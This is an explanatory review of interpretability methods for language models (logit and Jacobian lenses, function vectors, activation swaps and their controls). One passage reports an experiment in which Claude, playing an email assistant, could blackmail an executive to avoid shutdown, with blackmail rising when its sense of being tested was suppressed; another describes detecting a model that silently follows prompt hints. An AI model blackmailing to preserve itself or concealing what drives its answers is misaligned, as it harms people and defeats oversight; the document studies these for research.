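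Xu tested this on seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, using 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens each. Of these, 512 served only to compute an average final vector. For the other 1,024, Xu replaced the part of the final vector in the weakest 5% of directions with its average. Xu compared this with the same replacement in eight random subspaces, rescaling the change so that the vector moved equally far. The normalisation's divisor stayed fixed, which excluded the temperature effect.

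In every model, the change in the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. It changed the most likely token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. The loss rose by 0.17 to 1.23, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 0.79, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.2.

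The two measures disagree because they weight tokens differently. If δᵢ is the change in token i's logit, then, with both sums over all pairs of tokens,

distance moved by the logits (squared) = (1/V) Σ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²

change in the prediction ≈ ½ Σ pᵢpⱼ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²

The first sum counts every pair equally, and nearly all pairs consist of tokens the model would never choose. The second sum depends almost entirely on the few likely tokens.

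Xu then checked whether likely tokens differ along the weak directions by measuring how much of the squared difference between two tokens' rows lay in the weakest 5% of directions. This share was several times 5% for the two most likely tokens in each document, but below 5% for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Much of this gap is a general property of common tokens, since pairs drawn according to the model's average probabilities had 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs. The two most likely tokens in each document had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the pairs drawn by average probability.

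The effect is very uneven across documents. In a typical document, removing the weak directions raised the loss no more than removing random ones did, and the most affected tenth of documents accounted for most of the average. The strongest directions also remain important, since removing the top 5% raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom 5% in nine of the ten models.

The three studies are compatible because they describe different uses of weak directions. Cancedda's sink is at the first token in the middle of the network, the confidence neurons act through normalisation at the end, and Xu measured the direct route from the final vector to the logits. The distinction matters in Qwen3, where two or three near-zero directions diluted the effect of the merely weak ones. When Xu left out the near-zero directions, the prediction changed about 8 times as much as under random changes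 of equal length, up from about 4 times.

This doesn't make the final layer's scores wrong, because they already include every direction with the right weight. But methods that discard weak directions or judge an approximation by its distance from h can fail. A truncated pseudo-inverse or a sparse decomposition may approximate h closely and still miss what separates the two leading tokens. A small gap between the top scores is a reason to check for this. Xu did not test whether the same holds for middle layers.

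### Operations instead of answers

A vector can also change what the later layers do with other information. In the toy vocabulary where every token's vector has a third entry of 0, suppose the later layers swap the first two entries of h when the third is 1 and leave them unchanged when it is 0. Adding (0, 0, 1) then changes "cat" to "dog" and "dog" to "cat", even though this vector has a score of 0 for every token.

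The Jacobian lens would not necessarily help. If the third entry, g, can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, we can write the later layers' output as

(x₁ + g(x₂ − x₁), x₂ + g(x₁ − x₂))

The operation's derivative with respect to g is (x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), which is (−1, 1) for "cat" and (1, −1) for "dog". If "cat" and "dog" are equally common, these derivatives average to zero, so the J-lens assigns the operation no tokens.

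Function vectors are a real example. Researchers compute them by averaging a model's vectors over prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Adding the result to the model's vectors on a new prompt often makes the model perform the task. Such a vector is the same for every input, so a vector for "name the capital" can contain at most the operation, not the answer for each country, such as "Paris" for France or "Rome" for Italy.

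In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight phrasings. Even when a vector steered the model correctly more than 90% of the time, its 50 highest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception, because most of its top tokens in the base version of Llama were single characters, though not the right ones.

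Nadaf also compared steering with the logit lens for all 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if the steered model answered correctly more than 10% of the time. The lens counted as successful if the correct answer was among its top 10 tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
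| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf concludes from the 10 cases that the vectors work through directions the unembedding cannot decode, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases. That maximum came at layer 32, the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own prediction. Since the lens was applied to prompts without the function vector, the low figure means that the unsteered model rarely predicted the expected token, not that the lens missed an answer that was there.

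The scoring also differed. A steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in a short output, usually of up to five tokens, whereas the lens was scored on the answer's first token. An output that put "the city of" before the answer would count for steering but not for the lens. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered vectors, its best result for capitals in this model was only 7.8%. If that maximum includes the last layer, the steered model seldom began its output with the expected token, and the difference in scoring explains much of the gap.

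A further test used a tuned lens that could only rescale each entry of the vector and add a constant. Thirteen of the 14 gaps remained (the count differs slightly from the table). This lens could not swap two entries or rotate the space, so it would fail on the earlier example, in which the later layers swap the entries of h. The test rules out simple differences in scale between layers as the explanation for these gaps, but not the more general change of coordinates that a full tuned lens or a J-lens can correct.

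The most informative test used a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the unsteered vector. Nadaf tested it on new inputs and trained a second network on shuffled answers as a control. For object colours, the first network had the right colour in its top 10 more than 80% of the time, but so did the control, because there are only a few common colours.

In 5 of the 10 cases, the network clearly beat its control. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it found the answer 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. In these five cases, the vector contained information about the answer that the lens did not show. The encoding need not be nonlinear, as Nadaf suggests, because a linear map might have found it too. In the other five cases, the answer may be absent or harder to extract.

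The clearest sign that a vector represents an operation is that its token list is incoherent, yet it has the same kind of effect on many inputs with different answers. Some operations have readable names. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch" when the model had to decide whether to stay with its previous choice. But the absence of such a word is weak evidence that no operation is present.

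### Phrases and relations

Every entry in a token list is a single token, but many concepts have longer names. In one example from the J-lens paper, "prompt injection", an attempt to hide instructions for a model in the material it reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. In another, "black" was the first part of "blackmail", but would look like a colour without the context. More abstract concepts may spread over many tokens, none of which ranks high.

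The paper found some evidence that single tokens are an imperfect fit for the model's own directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about 10 times as much as random directions. But in the earlier of those layers, it amplified some directions learned by a sparse autoencoder even more, specifically those whose J-lens readings were most concentrated on a few tokens. The authors take this as a sign that these directions are closer to the ones the model uses, since sparse autoencoder directions do not have to match a token. They also propose ways to build vectors for phrases, which they expect others to improve.

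Several related fragments in a token list are good reason to suspect a phrase that has no single token. The J-lens paper also reports unreadable lists at some positions and layers, but doesn't estimate how common they are. These lists could reflect noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognise.

Even a complete list of the concepts in a residual vector h would leave out how they relate. Adding the token vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "ball" gives the same result for a red cube and a blue ball as for a blue cube and a red ball. If h were exactly this sum, no later layer could tell the two scenes apart from h alone. A model that answers questions about both scenes correctly must therefore store the pairing in some other way. It could store each color at the position of its object, so that the vector at "cube" contains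 "red", or it could use a direction for the combination that corresponds to no token.

Dawlah and colleagues also found that their classifiers could barely identify from the J-space component who was acting and who was acted upon. A simple check is to swap the roles in a prompt and compare the two token lists. If the lists stay the same while the model's answers change correctly, the relation is missing from the lists.

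### Grammar and position

Models also represent properties that affect the next word but aren't its topic, such as part of speech, and token readings can leave these out. In one experiment from the J-lens paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a question followed by a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the question was about the next word, the model correctly gave an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readings. When the question was about the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The result was similar for verb tense, with the word "past".

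The same was true of line length. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines at about the right column, but almost no numbers appeared in the readings. Numbers did appear when the model was asked for the number of characters, and they were most common when it was asked for the first letter of that number. The model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly all of the 11 passages.

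The behaviour shows that the model had the information in every case. It does not show that the vectors contained the same information in the same form, because the question came before the passage and could change how the model processed it. The comparison does show that the absence of "adjective" or "46" from a list is no evidence that the model failed to register the part of speech or the line width. Correct grammar or formatting with no corresponding word in the reading is the sign that the reading has left something out.

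An analysis of sparse autoencoder features suggests that such omissions are common. Only a small fraction of the features in Claude had directions aligned with the J-space. Low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping were the most common among the rest. This fits the paper's finding that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance beyond chance. However, a count of features depends on how the autoencoder divides up the space.

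Natural language autoencoders are meant to address these limits by replacing the list of tokens with sentences. One part of the system describes a vector in words, and another rebuilds the vector from the description. A sentence can name a phrase or specify that the cube is red and the ball is blue. According to the J-lens paper, such methods require much more compute than a lens and can produce descriptions with no basis in the vector. A small reconstruction error is only a partial safeguard, because a description that correctly guesses the surrounding text could also help to rebuild the vector, even if the vector doesn't contain what the description claims.

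## Testing a reading by changing the activation

Token lists, like written descriptions, can seem plausible and still be wrong. A lens that prints ten tokens at each of 40 positions and 25 layers returns 10,000 tokens, and anyone who knows the prompt will find some that seem to fit. Even a token that correctly describes something in the vector may describe content that the later layers don't use.

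*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a passage in Spanish with one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often for every task. The experimenters then replaced the "Spanish" component of the vectors with a "French" one. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for all eight passages tested. The token lists alone could not have shown which tasks depended on the "Spanish" component.

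A reading is faithful if changing the content it names changes the model's behaviour in the way the reading implies. Suppose a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and the lens shows "spider". If the model uses this concept to find the answer, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. To test this prediction, the experimenter changes only the part of the vector read as "spider", runs the remaining layers, and compares the effect with that of control edits, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

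### Swapping two token vectors

The swap uses v_s, the vector of the source token ("spider"), and v_t, the vector of the target token ("ant"), both for the layer being edited.

1. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. (In this section, V is this matrix and not the size of the vocabulary.)
2. Compute the coefficients c = V⁺h, where V⁺ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of V.
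3. Exchange the two entries of c. The result is σ(c).
4. Replace h with h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).
5. Run the remaining layers on h′ and compare the output with that of the unedited run.

For example, let "spider" = (1, 0, 0), "ant" = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 2). The inner products of h with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8. Correcting for the overlap between the vectors gives

c = (1/0.64) [1 −0.6; −0.6 1] (3.6, 2.8) = (3, 1)

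so the part of h in the plane of the two vectors is three "spider" plus one "ant". After the exchange it is one "spider" plus three "ant", which gives h′ = (2.8, 2.4, 2). The third entry, which lies outside the plane, has not changed.

The formula simplifies to

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

which shows that the swap always moves h along the difference between the two token vectors. The pseudo-inverse determines how far. If we used the scores, 3.6 and 2.8, in place of the coefficients, h would move by 0.8 times this difference instead of 2 times. The coefficients would then be 2.2 and 1.8, and "spider" would still be ahead.

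Over a whole vocabulary, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce h exactly, and the pseudo-inverse gives one of them. When V has only two columns and they aren't parallel, every point in their plane has exactly one pair of coefficients, because the only combination that gives zero is zero times each. If h lies outside the plane, V⁺ gives the coefficients of the nearest point in it.

The coefficient of "spider" still depends on the choice of partner, so it doesn't measure how much "spider" the vector contains in general. If "ant" were perpendicular to "spider", the coefficient would be 3.6 instead of 3. The swap can also leave related content in place, since a component for "spiders" may lie partly outside the plane. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" together when they edited the English concept behind a Chinese answer.

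### When the two vectors are nearly parallel

If v_s and v_t have the same length, the swap is a reflection:

h′ = h − 2(h · u)u

where u is the direction of v_t − v_s, scaled to length 1. The edit can therefore never be longer than twice the length of h, even if the coefficients are enormous. Take the earlier example of "big" = (7.07, 0.07) and "large" = (7.07, −0.07), with h = (1, 1). The coefficients are 7.14 and −7.00, yet exchanging them only turns h into (1, −1).

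The direction of the edit is less reliable. Suppose each estimated vector has length 1 and contains an error of length 0.1, with the two errors perpendicular to each other and to the true vectors. If the true vectors are also perpendicular, their difference is about 1.41 long, and the errors tilt it by about 6 degrees. If the true vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their difference is only 0.2 long, and the same errors tilt it by about 35 degrees. A swap between near-synonyms can therefore move the activation mostly in an unintended direction.

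If the two vectors differ in length, the edit can be very large. For v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (2, 0.02) and h = (3, 1), the coefficients are −97 and 50, and swapping them moves h to about (−144, −1.9). Scaling both vectors to the same length first prevents this.

### The J-space part and the remainder

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. In one run the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, using only targets that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

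The researchers tested whether directions outside the J-space, which might represent the same concept, work equally well. They split the concept vectors described earlier into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping along the J-space component put the target in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the J-space component holds only 6% to 7% of the variance.

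This comparison used edits of equal length, which favours the J-space component. Before rescaling, a component with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. A second experiment suggests that length doesn't explain the gap. The researchers told the model they might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected, while adding a concept's vector at the positions of the user's message. The J-space component led the model to report the concept nearly as often as the pure J-lens vector did. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

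The remainder's small effect could also pass through the J-space. If it leads a later layer to work out the concept again and write it in J-lens directions, the remainder has an effect only by restoring what the experimenters left out. They tested this by clamping, which means resetting the relevant J-lens coefficients at every layer and position to their values in the unedited run. In the notation of the swap, with the relevant J-lens vectors as the columns of V, clamping replaces h with

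h + V(c_clean − V⁺h)

With the clamp in place, the remainder's success rate in the naming test fell to zero. This shows that the effect passes through those coefficients, but the remainder may still contain information about the concept that this task doesn't need.

### Changing an intermediate step

Naming tests are limited because the word swapped in is also the word the model should say. Multi-step questions avoid this problem. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activation changed Claude's top answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such questions, with targets chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the expected new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

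Some other examples are further from factual recall. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activation changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme. When the model was choosing whether to repeat its previous choice or switch, exchanging the J-lens components for the two words reversed its decision in both directions.

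The researchers repeated the comparison between J-space and the remainder on 90 multi-step questions, this time using concept vectors made from prompts that imply the concept without naming it. The table shows both sets of results for Sonnet 4.5.

| Swap along | Named item reaches the top five | New multi-step answer becomes the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two tokens | 88% | 60% |
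| J-space component of a separately built vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coefficients clamped | 0% | 6% |

The remainder works much better on multi-step questions than on naming, but the clamp removes most of its effect. Without the clamp, one might conclude that over a quarter of the answers depended on content outside the J-space.

If the model uses a concept in many ways, the same swap should change its answers to many prompts. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with the edit doubled in size. Success depended on how closely the original vector aligned with the source token's J-lens vector. Both alignment and success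 were highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may differ from the directions it uses for them.

Removing J-lens components tests the same idea without choosing a target. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero with the widest range of layers. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

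### The same word at two positions

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran independent tests on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. Their slightly different swap removes the vector's whole component along the old token's direction and adds a multiple of that amount along the new one. As an upper limit, they copied the complete vector from the same position in a prompt about the new subject.

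To answer one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the token "Dallas", the J-lens ranked "Texas" among its top five tokens from layer 6. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of American cities, such swaps produced the new capital 92% of the time, about as often as copying the whole vector. For cities elsewhere in the world the rate was 98%, and random edits never produced the new capital.

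"Texas" was also readable at the last token of the prompt, from layer 23. Swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of American pairs and 22% of the others. On the Dallas prompt, the model answered "California" after the swap. In tests that copied whole vectors, the answer followed the vector at the city token up to layer 24 and the vector at the last token from layer 25.

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from "Texas" at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because J-lens directions were generally poor at changing the last token's output in this model. In a separate test, adding the target's row of W_U to the last token's vector reliably produced the target from layers 6 to 8, while J-lens vectors did so only from layers 22 to 30. The swap may therefore have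 failed partly because the direction was unsuitable.

Failed edits are hard to interpret. When Zahedi and colleagues gave the model a list of examples followed by a country and asked for its capital, swapping the country worked for 73% of pairs with J-lens vectors and 2% with rows of W_U. For antonyms and English–French translation, both kinds of swap failed at least 93% of the time. Copying the whole vector succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, so the information was there, but the lens had no good direction for it. Words with many meanings had the worst J-lens readings, perhaps because averaging over many texts blurs their different uses.

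An edit can also fail if it is made at too late a layer. In the capital and product prompts, swaps at the subject's token stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because later positions had already copied the relevant information.

### Other explanations

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers several ways such experiments could mislead.

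**Steering the output.** Adding a token's vector may simply make the model more likely to say that token. This could explain the "Rugby" result, but not why adding "ant" produces "6". It also fits poorly with the implanted-thought experiment, where adding the vector for "lightning" to the user's message made the model say "lightning" when it reported what it had detected, but not earlier in its reply.

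*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence against this explanation. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's performance when it had to name the implied country. When it had to name a different one, the removal made it wrongly name the implied concept about five times as often. Simple steering predicts the opposite, since removing "France" should make the model less likely to say it.

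Nanda considers steering a more serious problem for experiments with long responses. In one of them, Claude played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Removing the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They might have risen merely because the intervention kept the model from writing that it was being tested, since its earlier words affect what it writes next.

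Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, because none of the roughly 52 original responses that never mentioned a test contained blackmail either. If each had a 7% chance of containing blackmail, which was the rate after the edit, there would be only about a 2% chance that none of them did. This calculation treats the responses as independent, but they came from just six prompts, and responses that don't mention a test may differ in other ways.

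**Similarity between token vectors.** The vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. Swapping "France" for "China" would then also move h from "Paris" towards "Beijing", even if the model never used the country as an intermediate step. For an edit along v_China − v_France, the change in Beijing's score relative to Paris's is proportional to

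(v_Beijing − v_Paris) · (v_China − v_France)

which is positive if each capital's vector resembles its country's.

Swapping the answers directly is the natural control. If the country swap worked only through this overlap, swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" should work at least as well at the same layers. But in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the country swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, and Nanda accepts this as good evidence for a real intermediate step.

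The same control gave the opposite result in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better, so the swaps do not establish an intermediate step in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Zahedi and colleagues compared their state swaps with city swaps and random edits, but not with answer swaps, so similarity between the vectors could explain part of their 92% and 98%. This is a particular concern for the world cities, where the J-lens showed the capital at the last token no later than the country in 77% of cases.

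J-lens vectors only approximate the model's own directions, and Nanda expects the errors to matter more for edits than for readings. If the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the true one, removing the component along the estimate removes only 49% of the concept. Subtracting enough of the estimated vector to remove all of the concept would add unrelated content about as large as the concept was.

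A weak edit can therefore fail even though the reading is right, and a strong one can change the output by disrupting something else. Nanda and two students met this problem when studying four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean", that Qwen's J-lens often showed after ambiguous sentences. Subtracting the tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But removing the activation's components along those vectors had little effect, and subtracting the vectors at a single position had none. The researchers had used the largest strength at which the model still wrote coherently. They regard the result as preliminary evidence that the tokens matter, and acknowledge that steering may just be damaging the model.

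Repeating a test with directions from another method can help check whether a result comes from errors in the first method. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Vectors made from average differences between activations also worked at these layers, so errors in the J-lens are unlikely to explain the order.

In the collection of invited commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long also object that the J-lens selects vectors for their effect on later output, so we should expect these vectors to have unusually large effects inside the model. Their influence therefore doesn't show that they belong to a single system with shared mechanisms. This objection applies more to broad claims about a "workspace" than to individual swaps, because a large effect alone would not explain why the answer changes to the right number of legs.

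### Using the lens as a detector

A lens can also be useful without any edits if its readings reveal hidden behaviour better than the model's text does. A commenter on the review tested this with a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B. The model sometimes followed hints in its prompt without mentioning it, and the commenter knew which cases these were. On new examples, a detector based on the lens scored 0.746, while a baseline that used only word counts from the text, weighted by how distinctive each word was, scored 0.690. The lens's lead was smaller than the minimum the commenter had set in advance.

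The commenter also checked for false alarms by giving prompts without hints the labels of matching prompts with hints. The score was 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the commenter describes as chance. If chance is 0.5, as it is on the most common scale for detectors, the whole interval lies above it, so some of the 0.746 may reflect differences between the prompts rather than hidden behaviour.

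One result favoured the lens. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the detector still scored 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing random passages of the same length. Other tools that the commenter had trained to describe the model's activations in words stopped working under these conditions. This is one informal test of one behaviour, but it fits Nanda's view that the J-lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

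### A checklist for published readings

1. Find out which lens, layer and position produced the tokens, and whether the authors picked the example by hand.
2. Read the tokens themselves and compare them with those from unrelated prompts. Common words can improve a lens's score without saying anything about the vector, as they did in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*.
3. Check that the reading led to a specific prediction. The best predictions require the model to say something other than the word swapped in.
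4. Look for controls: a random edit of the same length, a direct swap of the answer, and a task that the edit should not affect.
5. Check the strength of the edit and how the authors chose the layer. Zahedi and colleagues chose the best layer on half of their examples and scored the other half, which changed their success rates by at most five percentage points.
6. If an edit failed, see whether copying the whole vector at the same place worked. If it did, the information was there and the direction may have been wrong.
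7. Look at which prompts the success rate leaves out. The 92% for American cities comes from the 25 questions out of 46 that Gemma had answered correctly to begin with.
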